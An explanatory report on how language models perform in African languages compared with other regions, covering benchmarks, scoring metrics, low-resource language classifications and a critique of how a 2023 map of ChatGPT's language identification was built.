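# How Language Model Performance Differs Between Continents, and the Case for Supporting African Languages

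## What does it mean for a language model to work worse in one part of the world?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. The same model can be fluent and accurate in English but make basic mistakes in Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal. When researchers group test results by world region, models usually score lowest in African languages.

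The claim that language models "work worse in Africa" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is how well a model works in the languages of a place, such as whether it can follow a question in Hausa or translate a leaflet into Yoruba. The second is how well it answers questions about the place, in whatever language they are asked. The third is how well it serves the people who live there, many of whom speak several languages and can pick the one in which the model does best.

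The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives results on both language and local knowledge. One evaluation across 83 languages found substantially lower performance in languages with non-Latin scripts and in languages with few digital resources. In a different study, about everyday life, models correctly answered 79% of the questions about US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. A model that knows little about Ethiopia could still write good Amharic, the country's most prominent language, but a test can easily mix language ability with local knowledge. If someone asks in Amharic about an Ethiopian holiday and gets a wrong answer, they can't tell from the answer alone whether the model misread the Amharic or never learned about the holiday.

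How well a model serves people is harder to judge, because it depends on more than the model itself. If an assistant is poor in Twi, a major language of Ghana, a clerk in Accra who reads English easily loses little, but a neighbour who reads only Twi may get nothing useful from it. Usage figures are not a reliable measure either. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI adoption was probably below 10% across much of Africa, but phone prices and patchy internet access would keep that number low even if every model wrote perfect Twi.

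This report focuses on how well models perform in the languages themselves. It discusses local knowledge and service to people where the evidence on language is relevant to them.

### How a model learns and how researchers test it

A language model learns the grammar of a language such as Yoruba from text, not from rules written by programmers. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, through the network. Most of this text comes from the web. At each point the network predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe models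 going through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Developers then use smaller sets of examples and human ratings of the model's answers to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant.

A model's ability in Yoruba depends on how much Yoruba text it was trained on, how good that text was, and how much of what it learned from other languages carries over. African languages make up a very small part of the text on the web.

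Researchers compare languages with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Many comparisons between world regions go back to FLORES-200, a translation benchmark made of sentences that people translated into about 200 languages. Other researchers built on it to make SIB-200, where the model sorts sentences by topic, and Belebele, which has multiple-choice questions on short passages in 122 language variants. Using the same items in every language makes the scores comparable as long as the translations are good, but sometimes they aren't. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) attributes Yoruba's low translation scores to known problems in the FLORES data.

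The usual score for multiple-choice tests is accuracy, the percentage of right answers. Random guessing among four options gets about 25%, so a score of 30% shows almost no ability.

F1 suits tasks in which a system has to pick out items of one class, such as all the Hausa sentences in a pile of web text. It combines precision (P), the share of the sentences labelled Hausa that really are Hausa, with recall (R), the share of the real Hausa sentences that the system found:

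F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Researchers often multiply the result by 100. Suppose the pile holds 100 Hausa sentences, and the system labels 160 sentences as Hausa, 80 of them correctly. Recall is 80%, precision is 50%, and F1 is about 62, compared with a plain average of 65. F1 is closer than the average to the lower figure, so labelling everything as Hausa does not produce a high score.

A sentence can have many correct translations, so translation scores measure how closely a machine translation resembles a human one. chrF++ runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short runs of characters, single words and word pairs the two translations share. It combines precision and recall much as F1 does, with more weight on recall. Counting characters helps with languages that put a lot of meaning into one word. In Swahili, *ninasoma* means "I am reading" and *tunasoma* means "we are reading". If a system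 wrote one instead of the other, a score based on whole words would give no credit for it, while chrF++ would give partial credit for the shared *nasoma*. A good translation that uses different words from the human one scores poorly, and a score of 50 does not mean that half the sentence is right. chrF++ works best for comparing two systems that translate into the same language. Comparisons between target languages are rougher because spelling and word length affect the overlap.

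Most languages have no score. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) checked nine multilingual benchmarks against a list of 8,168 languages and found only 210 of those languages in at least one benchmark. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sahara, a benchmark that covers 517 African languages, but only for language identification, the task of naming the language of a text. Its translation data cover 29 African languages and its reading comprehension data 25. An average score "for Africa" therefore includes only the languages that someone has tested, which tend to be the better-supported ones.

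### What "low-resource" means

Researchers call most African languages low-resource. The term is useful when it means a language with little digital text, labelled data (text that people have marked up with the right answers) or software, however many people speak it, but researchers use it more loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the field's main archive and found the label, or one like it, applied to 1,073 languages, with anything from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) groups the definitions in use under four aspects: social and political constraints, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and linguistic knowledge, and speakers' say in the technology built for them. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers "low-resourced"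 because it describes a state that can change, while "low-resource" suggests a permanent trait. Its example is Arabic, which moved out of that state through additional effort.

The best-known measure comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They compared nearly 2,500 languages by labelled data, counted as datasets in two large catalogues, and by unlabelled text, counted as Wikipedia pages. They then grouped the languages into six classes, whose names are still used. The table gives their counts for each class, with African examples from Adelani (2025), *Natural language processing for African languages*, a doctoral thesis that dates from 2022.

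| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Speakers | African examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Nigerian Pidgin, Fon, Mossi, Dholuo |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Igbo, Somali, Oromo, Kinyarwanda |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu |
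| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Afrikaans |
| 4 | Underdogs | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | None |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | Arabic |

A language's class doesn't reliably indicate how many people speak it. Nigerian Pidgin has about 121 million speakers but is in the bottom class. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages of roughly similar size. The one with 29 million native speakers had 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the one with 18 million had 5,500.

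The scheme is becoming outdated, in particular because Wikipedia is a weak measure of how much text exists in a language. Adelani lists 44 megabytes of Swahili text on Wikipedia and about 3,200 in a large collection of web pages. Regrading by the web collection moves Swahili and Amharic from class 2 to class 3, and Somali from class 1 to class 3. *BYOL* (2026), which describes a way of adding languages to existing models, replaces the classes with tiers based on the number of words of web text. A language with up to 5 million words is extremely low-resource, one with 5 million to 2 billion is low-resource, and the high-resource tier starts above 100 billion.

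Researchers still use the old classes but differ on which ones count as low-resource. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource and class 3 as a middle group. Adelani counts class 3 as low-resource too, so Afrikaans, a class 3 language, is low-resource under Adelani's definition but in the middle group under *MLAIRE*'s.

The classes work well as a rough ranking. Massoud and Ahmadi scored languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource, from web text to dictionaries. When they compared pairs of languages from different classes, the language in the higher class had the higher score 96.2% of the time. Scores can still vary widely within a class, and those in class 0 range from 0 to 60. Massoud and Ahmadi also warn that their index measures how well technology could serve a language, which may be very different from how well it does. The same warning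 applies to the six classes, which also count the resources that exist without considering their quality.

### Africa's languages and their speakers

The reference work Ethnologue lists more than 2,000 languages spoken in Africa. Other estimates run from about 1,250 to over 3,000, mostly because linguists disagree about where a dialect becomes a language. The total also depends on which languages are included. According to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), Ethnologue includes languages that nobody now speaks from childhood if a community still identifies with them, as well as languages from elsewhere that have become established in a country.

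Africa's largest language family is Niger-Congo, which has over 1,500 languages between Senegal and South Africa, including Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo and Zulu. Afro-Asiatic languages dominate the north and the Horn of Africa and include Arabic, Amharic, Oromo, Somali and, further west, Hausa. Two smaller groupings are Nilo-Saharan, in the centre and east, and Khoisan, in the south-west. Many linguists doubt that the languages within either grouping share an ancestor and use the names for convenience. Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, is most closely related to languages of Indonesia. "African languages" is therefore a geographical term. Hausa and Swahili are no more closely related than Arabic and English, and Amharic has its own script, so a model can transfer less from one African language to another than the shared label suggests.

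Adelani gives these speaker numbers for five of the most widely used, from Ethnologue figures of about 2021:

| Language | Family | Where people mainly speak it | First-language speakers | All speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Tanzania, Kenya and neighbouring countries | 16 million | 71–106 million |
| Hausa | Afro-Asiatic | Nigeria, Niger | 51 million | 77 million |
| Amharic | Afro-Asiatic | Ethiopia | 32 million | 57 million |
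| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | Nigeria, Benin | 44 million | 46 million |
| Nigerian Pidgin | English-based creole | Nigeria | 8 million | 121 million |

Second-language speakers are hard to count, as the range for Swahili shows. Newer figures differ somewhat. The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria’s Pidgin, most spoken language in Africa for 2025* still gives a total of 121 million Pidgin speakers, but only about 5 million first-language speakers. Intelpoint's *English language holds global lead with 1.5 billion speakers*, a secondary compilation, gives a total of 94.4 million Hausa speakers.

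Official languages have a higher status than these. By Adelani's count, English is official in about 21 African countries, French in about 21, Arabic in 11 and Portuguese in six, with some countries on more than one list. Swahili is official in four. Adebara and colleagues note that Nigeria recognises only three of its 512 indigenous languages, and those only at regional level. Even official status can be mostly symbolic. The African Union recognises Swahili but publishes its website and documents in English and French. Major newspapers and government publications across the continent also appear mainly in English, French or Portuguese.

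Most people move between several of these layers. Someone in Lagos may speak Yoruba at home, Pidgin at the market and English at work. Pidgin, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo together have about 275 million speakers in Adelani's figures, compared with a Nigerian population of 211 million. Some of those speakers live in Niger or Benin, but much of the excess must be people counted more than once. Online, people also switch languages within a single message, which Adebara and colleagues attribute partly to platforms' poor support for typing and spell-checking in African languages. Benchmarks made from FLORES do not test this kind of writing because each sentence is in one language.

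Multilingualism also makes a country's score depend heavily on how it is calculated. An equal-language average gives a language with 5,000 speakers the same weight as Hausa. A speaker-weighted average counts each language in proportion to its speakers, which requires deciding whether to include only first languages.

Researchers also differ on which languages count as African. Azime and colleagues count 57 in FLORES-200, including Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic, as well as Afrikaans, which grew out of Dutch in South Africa. Their list includes Kanuri and Tamasheq twice each, once per script. The 14 African languages in AfroBench-Lite, a smaller benchmark they use in the same work, include neither Arabic nor Afrikaans. Adelani treats Afrikaans as indigenous but groups Arabic with English and French. These choices affect the totals because the disputed languages are among those with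 the most text. Of the African languages Azime and colleagues count, Egyptian Arabic has the most Wikipedia articles, followed by Afrikaans and then Swahili. A study that leaves out Egyptian Arabic and Afrikaans will report less African text and, most likely, a lower average score for African languages from the same models.

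## How large are the gaps between continents today?

On the same test questions, language models released between 2024 and 2026 score roughly 15 to 28 percentage points lower in African languages than in European ones, depending on the model and the task. These figures come from two studies that compared world regions. Benchmarks built around African languages, such as AfroBench and IrokoBench, can't show how Africa compares with regions such as South Asia.

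### Text tasks in about 200 languages

*mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) combines existing datasets into one benchmark and groups the languages into eight regions. It uses only data that people wrote or translated, and excludes machine-translated tests, whose errors can look like mistakes by the model.

Four of the five text tasks build on FLORES-200. Language identification uses 1,012 sentences in each of 204 languages, topic classification has seven possible topics, reading comprehension has 900 questions per language, and translation is tested both into and out of English. The fifth task is natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This task covers 59 languages, with 600 sentence pairs in each.

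The three models were Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose weights anyone can download, and two available only through their companies' services, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model ran once on each test, with all instructions in English. These results are for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the three in African languages. Translation scores are chrF++, and the others are accuracy in percent.

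| Region | Language identification | Topic classification | Reading comprehension | Inference | Translation into English | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 80.0 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 64.2 | 46.2 | 32.0 |
| Americas and Oceania | 99.5 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 46.8 | 52.6 | 42.9 |
| South Asia | 87.2 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 71.4 | 59.6 | 39.2 |
| Southeast Asia | 86.6 | 84.5 | 81.7 | 75.4 | 57.6 | 42.1 |
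| West and Central Asia | 99.5 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 75.2 | 60.8 | 45.9 |
| East Asia | 99.8 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 76.6 | 57.4 | 32.8 |
| Eastern Europe | 97.8 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 75.7 | 63.9 | 51.1 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 97.9 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 83.6 | 66.2 | 56.9 |

The three models' averages over the four tasks other than translation are as follows. The original table's caption lists Gemini before GPT-4o, but the paper's discussion shows that GPT-4o's column comes before Gemini's.

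| Region | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 60.4 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Americas and Oceania | 64.3 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| South Asia | 77.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Southeast Asia | 75.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| West and Central Asia | 85.7 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| East Asia | 86.9 | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 85.3 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 88.1 | 90.8 | 89.2 |

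Africa has the lowest average for all three models, and it comes last on every task except inference. Gemini 2.0 Flash gets about 26% of answers wrong in African languages and 11% in Western European languages. For GPT-4o the error rates are 32% and 9%, and for Gemma 3 27B they are 40% and 12%.

The choice of model matters far more for African languages than for European ones. The three models' averages lie within three points of each other in Western Europe, but in Africa Gemini is almost 14 points ahead of Gemma. A developer who chooses Gemma, which can run on the developer's own computers, loses very little accuracy on a French app but, on average, a lot on an app in an African language. Gemini's gap between the two regions is narrower partly because its results are weaker in the best-supported languages. In reading comprehension, it scores 87.2 in Western Europe, compared with 92.6 for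 GPT-4o.

Translation into English gives the fairest comparison of translation quality between regions, because every output is in the same language. Gemini's score for Africa is 20 points below its score for Western Europe. In translation from English, East Asia scores almost as low as Africa, but this is probably weak evidence of how well models write Chinese or Japanese. Words in these languages are written with very few characters, so one different word choice removes more of the overlap that chrF++ measures.

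Azime and colleagues reprint most of these results in their 2026 report, but give Gemini an average of 77.5 for Africa instead of 74.0. Their regional averages match the mean of language identification and topic classification alone, so the original figures better reflect overall performance.

### Why the Americas score below Africa on one task

On inference, Gemini scored 46.8 for the Americas and Oceania, more than 17 points below its score for Africa. GPT-4o scored 49.1 and Gemma 46.1. The task has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%.

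Beyene and colleagues think the choice of languages is the likely reason that the high scores for the Americas and Oceania disappear on the inference test. FLORES-200 and the tests made from it include only about five languages from the region, two of them creoles. The inference test has 11, including Otomi and Wixarika, two indigenous languages of Mexico with very little digital text.

This weakens the claim that Africa is the worst-served region. Azime and colleagues count 57 African languages in FLORES-200, so the African average includes many more poorly supported languages than the American one does. If FLORES-200 had included dozens of indigenous American languages, the Americas might well have come last on the other tasks too. The results do support the narrower claim that, among the languages the common benchmarks cover, the African ones score lowest as a group.

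The regional labels also refer to where a language comes from, which may differ from where most of its speakers live. English, Spanish and Portuguese count as European, although most people in the Americas speak one of them. The score for the Americas therefore has little bearing on how well GPT-4o works for a Spanish speaker in Mexico City, and the African score does not measure how well it works for someone in Dakar who writes in French.

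A continental average can hide large differences between language families. On reading comprehension, Gemini scored 87.8 in Indo-European languages, which include English and Hindi, and 84.6 in Afro-Asiatic languages. It scored 73.4 in Atlantic-Congo languages, a branch of Niger-Congo that includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, and 58.0 in Nilotic languages, which include Dholuo. The Afro-Asiatic score is high partly because the family includes Arabic and Hebrew, which have far more text than most of its languages.

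### The gap is wider in speech

These family results cover only languages in both the text and speech tests, so the two can be compared. When the reading comprehension passages were recordings instead of text, Gemini's score fell by 9 points in Indo-European languages, to 78.4. It fell by 21 points in Atlantic-Congo languages, to 52.4, and by 18 points in Nilotic languages, to 40.0, compared with 25 for random guessing.

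Beyene and colleagues measure transcription by character error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra characters per 100 characters of correct text. The audio version of GPT-4o made about 60 errors per 100 characters in African languages, which makes a transcript useless for most purposes, and 12 in Western European ones. Gemini did much better, with 18 in African languages and 7 in Western European ones. Qwen 2 Audio, an open-weight model, did not correctly identify the language of any African recording.

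When GPT-4o and Gemini misidentified a spoken African language, they often named another African one, GPT-4o in 22.4% of the African recordings and Gemini in 15%. The models can evidently recognize that a recording is in some African language but often can't identify which one. That could matter for a phone service that has to identify the caller's language before it can answer.

Whether Africa is clearly last in speech depends on the model. Averaged across the three speech tasks measured by accuracy, Gemini scored 64.2 for Africa and 64.1 for the Americas and Oceania, compared with 82.8 for Western Europe. GPT-4o scored 52.5 for Africa, well below its score for every other region.

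Many Africans learned to read and write in English, French or Portuguese and use their first language mainly for talking. A voice assistant may be their main reason to want a model that works in that language. Weak speech recognition could therefore exclude them, and better text performance would not help them much.

### Everyday reasoning in newer models

All the models in that comparison have successors. *Global PIQA* (2025), in its 2026 version, has results for several of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built this benchmark of everyday reasoning by hand. The questions concern such things as how objects behave, what people use them for and in what order events happen. The benchmark covers 141 language varieties in two parts, or splits:

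- The parallel split has 103 questions with four options each. Two native English speakers wrote them to depend as little as possible on local culture. A Gemini model translated them into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations.
- The non-parallel split has 100 different questions for each of 136 varieties, with two options each. Speakers wrote most of them directly in their own language, and about 60% refer to local food, customs or other features of local life.

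The parallel split mainly measures language ability, because its content is the same in every language. The non-parallel split also tests local knowledge, but its difficulty varies by language, so it is a poor basis for ranking regions.

Even the parallel questions needed adjustment. At least 25 of the varieties use the same word for "dissolve" and "melt", which made one question about sugar unanswerable, so the researchers dropped it for all varieties. They also dropped two questions about compass directions from the set for Ekpeye, because the language, spoken in southern Nigeria, has no words for north, south, east and west.

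The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88.1% on the parallel split for European languages and 60.5% for Sub-Saharan African ones, a gap of almost 28 points. The European group includes the varieties of French, Spanish and Portuguese spoken in the Americas. Gemma 3 27B had about the same gap in the earlier study, but the tests differ too much to show whether Google's open models have improved.

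Gemma's African average is also lower than its average for low-resource languages worldwide, which is 75.0%. "Low-resource" here means the two lowest of the six classes that Joshi and colleagues defined. Six of the 16 Sub-Saharan languages in the parallel split belong to a higher class, so the region would score above that average if class determined the result. One likely reason it doesn't is that many low-resource languages from other regions are closely related to a language with much more text for the model to learn from. Bhojpuri and Haryanvi are close to Hindi, and Faroese is close to Icelandic and Norwegian. Idoma and Urhobo, two Nigerian languages in the test, have no relative with comparable amounts of text.

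The seven closed models, which people can use only through the companies' services, also do worse in Sub-Saharan African languages than in European ones. Some of them average over 90% across all languages, but each has a very large gap between its best and its worst language on the parallel split:

| Model | Best language | Worst language | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | English, 100% | Ekpeye, 32% | 68 |
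| Gemini 3 Flash | Serbian, 99% | Ekpeye, 33% | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Norwegian Bokmål, 96% | Ekpeye, 24% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Peruvian Spanish, 99% | Ekpeye, 28% | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Sinhala, 95% | Ekpeye, 18% | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Serbian, 92% | Bambara, 20% | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Finnish, 99% | Ekpeye, 20% | 79 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best of these models overall. Guessing would score 25%, so none of the seven shows much ability in Ekpeye. Machine translations into Ekpeye and Idoma were also so poor that native speakers practically had to rewrite them, changing an average of 274 and 209 characters per question, respectively, compared with about 25 across all languages.

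However, a single language can produce a large gap between the best and worst languages, so that gap is a poor measure of a whole continent. The best score that any model reached in each language is more informative. These best scores average about 84% across the 16 Sub-Saharan languages in the parallel split, compared with 99% across the 17 Western European ones, so no single closed model can average more than about 84% in the Sub-Saharan group.

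About four-fifths of that 15-point difference comes from four Nigerian languages: Ekpeye (33%), Idoma (37%), Isoko (60%) and Urhobo (66%). The best scores in the other 12 languages average 95%, with 99% in Hausa, 98% in Swahili and Amharic, and 93% in Yoruba. In those 12, the best closed models score within a few points of their results in European languages, at least on multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. Each language has only about 100 questions, which gives a score near 90% a margin of error of about six points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

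The four languages alone can't explain the result for Gemma 4 31B. Even if it had scored no better than chance in those four, its average in the other 12 would be about 72%, 16 points below its European average. In early 2026, the best closed models failed mainly in a few languages with very little text, while the best open-weight model was also much weaker across the rest of the group.

The results also depend on how the region is defined. *Global PIQA* puts Algerian, Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic in a separate North African group, where the best scores range from 96% to 99%. Adding them to the Sub-Saharan languages would raise the average best score from 84% to 86%.

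### What models know about each continent

Models' local knowledge can lag behind their language ability. In Lingala, a major language of the two Congos, the best score falls from 92% on the parallel split of *Global PIQA* to 72% on the non-parallel split. In Plateau Malagasy, it falls from 95% to 76%. These drops are more serious than they look, because the non-parallel questions have only two options and guessing would score 50%. The researchers take the drops as a sign of weaker cultural knowledge, but the questions in these two languages may also be harder.

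Tests in a single language avoid mixing the two abilities. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions in English. Each question asks for a list of three to ten facts from a Wikipedia table, such as all the Academy Awards that a film won. Across model families and sizes, the models did best on questions about the Americas and Europe and worst on those about Africa and Asia. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute this to training text that contains too little about Africa and Asia, a plausible explanation that they did not test. The African result rests on a small sample, because 78% of the questions are about North America and most of the rest are about Europe and Asia.

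Models can make up for this kind of gap in knowledge more easily than for weak language skills. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave Claude Opus 4.6 the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, its F1 score over all regions rose from 34.6 to 84.7. A model that can search the web may therefore answer well about a place it knows little about, as long as a page with the answer exists, but search helps less if the model can't understand the question.

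A French-language quiz gave the opposite ranking of continents. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open-weight models on 8,640 trivia questions and used another model to label the questions by continent. They then grouped the models by where the developers are based:

| Origin of models | Questions about Africa | Questions about North America | Questions about Asia | Questions about Europe |
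|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 57% | 56% | 56% | 52% |
| North America | 61% | 61% | 59% | 53% |
| Asia | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |

Even the European models did worst on questions about Europe. The main reason is probably the mix of questions. Many of the 341 questions about Africa concern famous subjects such as ancient Egypt, while the 4,288 about Europe include French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. Mosolova and Seddah also see a rough link between a smaller model's origin and the regions it knows best, but the link is less clear when they include larger models, most of which are North American and more accurate overall.

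Neither the trivia study nor *ListQA* used questions of equal difficulty for each continent, so their results do not really contradict each other. A score for knowledge of Africa depends heavily on whether the questions are about the pyramids or last year's local elections. The language comparisons are more reliable on this point because most of them use the same sentences or questions in every language.

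The same caution applies to the largest gap in this area, which Bengio and colleagues report as 79% for US culture and 12% for Ethiopian culture. The best model got 93% on the Amharic questions in the non-parallel split of *Global PIQA*, which are all culturally specific. The two results come from different questions and models, and almost certainly from different formats. A score of 12% is far below what guessing between two options would get, so the models in the first test probably had to answer without options to choose from. Recognising the right answer about Ethiopian life is much easier than recalling it, and someone in Addis Ababa who asks an assistant a question needs it to recall the answer.

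## How was the map that shows Africa as least supported made?

Africa is the palest continent on a 2023 world map of ChatGPT's language ability. For *Fumbling in Babel*, Chen, Adebara and colleagues (2023) asked two versions of ChatGPT to name the language of about 10,000 sentences, then shaded each country on the map by the average score of its languages. They published a revised version in June 2024. Both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from June 2023 and are long out of date, so the map shows only how ChatGPT performed then. Much of the pattern probably comes from which languages the researchers could find data for.

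### How the test worked

The researchers built a dataset called Babel-670 from three existing collections:

| Collection | Languages used | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AfroLID (African languages) | 517 | 7,755 |
| FLORES-200 | 148 | 2,220 |
| AmericasNLP 2022 (indigenous languages of the Americas) | 5 | 75 |

AfroLID is a language identification tool that covers only African languages. To train it, Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues (2022) gathered 100 million sentences from sources such as religious texts, newspapers and government documents, and kept the 517 languages with at least 2,000 sentences each.

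When a language appeared in two of the collections, Chen and colleagues used the more recently released one, because the models were less likely to have seen it in training. The Hausa and Yoruba sentences therefore come from AfroLID's collection, although FLORES-200 also includes both languages.

Each language had 15 test sentences. The model received ten sentences at a time, drawn at random from all the languages, and had to reply with a numbered list of language names. It could answer "Unknown". In other runs, it had to give standard three-letter codes instead of names, such as *yor* for Yoruba, or was first given one or five worked examples.

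There were three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the prompt listed only the languages that occurred in that batch, usually about ten. At the medium level, it listed 30 languages, including those in the batch. At the hard level, there was no list, so the model had to name each language without options to choose from.

Most languages have more than one name, so the researchers accepted any name listed in Ethnologue or in a software package of language names, such as "Español" for Spanish. They also accepted related varieties, such as "Northeastern Dinka" for Southwestern Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Without this rule the scoring would have been harsh, because GPT-4 answered just "Dinka" for 87% of the Southwestern Dinka sentences. To apply the rule, they grouped languages that shared any name, which reduced the 670 languages to 595 groups.

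With this lenient scoring and no worked examples, the models named the following shares of sentences correctly:

| Level | Names in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 10 | 24.9% | 66.0% |
| Medium | 30 | 20.3% | 49.1% |
| Hard | None | 17.4% | 28.3% |

The map uses GPT-4's results at the hard level, which the researchers considered closest to ordinary use. At that level GPT-4 handled a language either well or, apparently, not at all, with an F1 score of zero for 382 languages and above 90 for 100.

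Some of those zeros could be bad luck, because 15 sentences is a small sample. If GPT-4 recognised a language one time in ten, it would have about a 20% chance of missing all 15 sentences. But bad luck can't explain hundreds of zeros, and a true rate of one in ten would be poor anyway.

### From scores to colours

To colour the map, Chen and colleagues used Ethnologue to find where each language is mainly spoken. Each country's shade shows the average F1 score of the tested languages located there, with every language weighted equally. Places with no tested language, such as Antarctica, have no colour.

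This average can be low even where GPT-4 made no mistakes on a country's own languages. GPT-4 recognised every English sentence in the test, but English scored only 76.92 because GPT-4 also labelled other languages as English. With 100% recall, that score implies a precision of 62.5%, which corresponds to 24 sentences labelled English, 15 of them correctly. The other nine were in languages such as Nigerian Pidgin, Cameroonian Pidgin, Somali and Swahili. French scored only 56.23 for the same reason. GPT-4 recognised all the French sentences, but it also labelled as French other sentences from French-speaking Africa, some of which mix in French words.

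If English and French were the only tested languages located in Canada, Canada's value would be about 67, even though GPT-4 correctly identified every sentence in both languages. The other 33 points would be lost because of mistakes on other languages, many of them African.

The same thing happened within Africa. GPT-4 often answered "Yoruba" when given text in a language with many accent marks, including Igala, Igede and Gokana, which are also spoken in Nigeria. Each of these errors lowered Yoruba's precision. A language's F1 score therefore depends on which other languages are in the test, and this test included hundreds of small African languages that GPT-4 could mistake for a larger one. These small languages lowered the continent's average both through their own scores of zero and by reducing the scores of better-known languages.

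### The choice of languages

Babel-670 includes about a quarter of Africa's languages but only about 3% of the roughly 5,000 spoken elsewhere.

The two samples also contain different kinds of languages. An African language needed only 2,000 sentences to be included, so a translation of the New Testament, with nearly 8,000 verses, was more than enough. Most of the languages from other continents come from FLORES-200, where widely spoken languages such as Finnish, Tamil and Vietnamese are much more common. Papua New Guinea has over 800 languages, more than any other country, but Tok Pisin, an English-based creole and one of the country's main common languages, is the only language in Babel-670 that developed there. Papua New Guinea would very likely be much paler on the map if the sample had covered its languages as thoroughly as Cameroon's.

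A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two continents each have ten large languages, on which a model scores 90, and 100 small ones, on which it scores zero. The model serves both continents equally well, but if researchers test all 110 languages on one continent and only the ten large ones on the other, the first continent's average is about 8 and the second's is 90.

The published totals show how wide the contrast was in Babel-670. When GPT-4 had to answer with language codes, at the hard level and without examples, it got 21.47% of all the sentences right, or about 2,158. It got 7.72% of the sentences from the African collection right, or about 599. That leaves about 1,559 correct answers among the 2,295 other sentences, or 68%. The gap is large, but it compares a broad sample of African languages with a narrow sample of mostly better-supported ones.

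A newer study gives an idea of how much a broader sample from the rest of the world changes the picture. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, tested OpenAI's models on several sets of languages, using text that ranges from Bible translations to social media posts. These are the F1 scores of two of the models:

| Languages tested | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,351 languages worldwide | 62.0 | 70.3 |
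| African languages among them | 57.3 | 66.6 |
| 76 widely supported languages | 89.0 | 91.8 |

GPT-5 scored 25 points lower on the African languages than on the 76 widely supported ones, but less than 4 points lower than on the large worldwide set. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. This suggests that a fairer sample would remove most, though probably not all, of the contrast on the 2023 map.

The 4-point difference is a rough estimate of the true gap. The worldwide set includes the African languages, so the gap between Africa and the rest of the world must be somewhat larger. The texts also differ between sets, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues advise comparing systems only within the same set. For many of the smallest languages, the Bible is almost the only test text available, and it may have been in GPT-5's training data.

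### Differences in text and script

Babel-670 also tested African languages on a different kind of text. *AfroScope* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) found that religious texts, mostly Bible translations, make up 94.7% of the sentences in AfroLID's collection. Several of Chen and colleagues' African example sentences begin with what look like verse numbers. The Vietnamese sentence printed beside them comes from FLORES-200 and is about city-states.

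It's hard to say which continent this favoured. Bible translations are among the few texts that many small languages have online, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them before, even though the collection was released recently. But FLORES-200 was public too. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had seen some test sentences in training, because a few languages with very little data scored surprisingly well, such as Guarani, Jingpho and Kurdish, none of which is African.

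For 46 African languages, the test could have used the matching FLORES-200 sentences instead. That would have given a much cleaner comparison, though only for the better-supported African languages.

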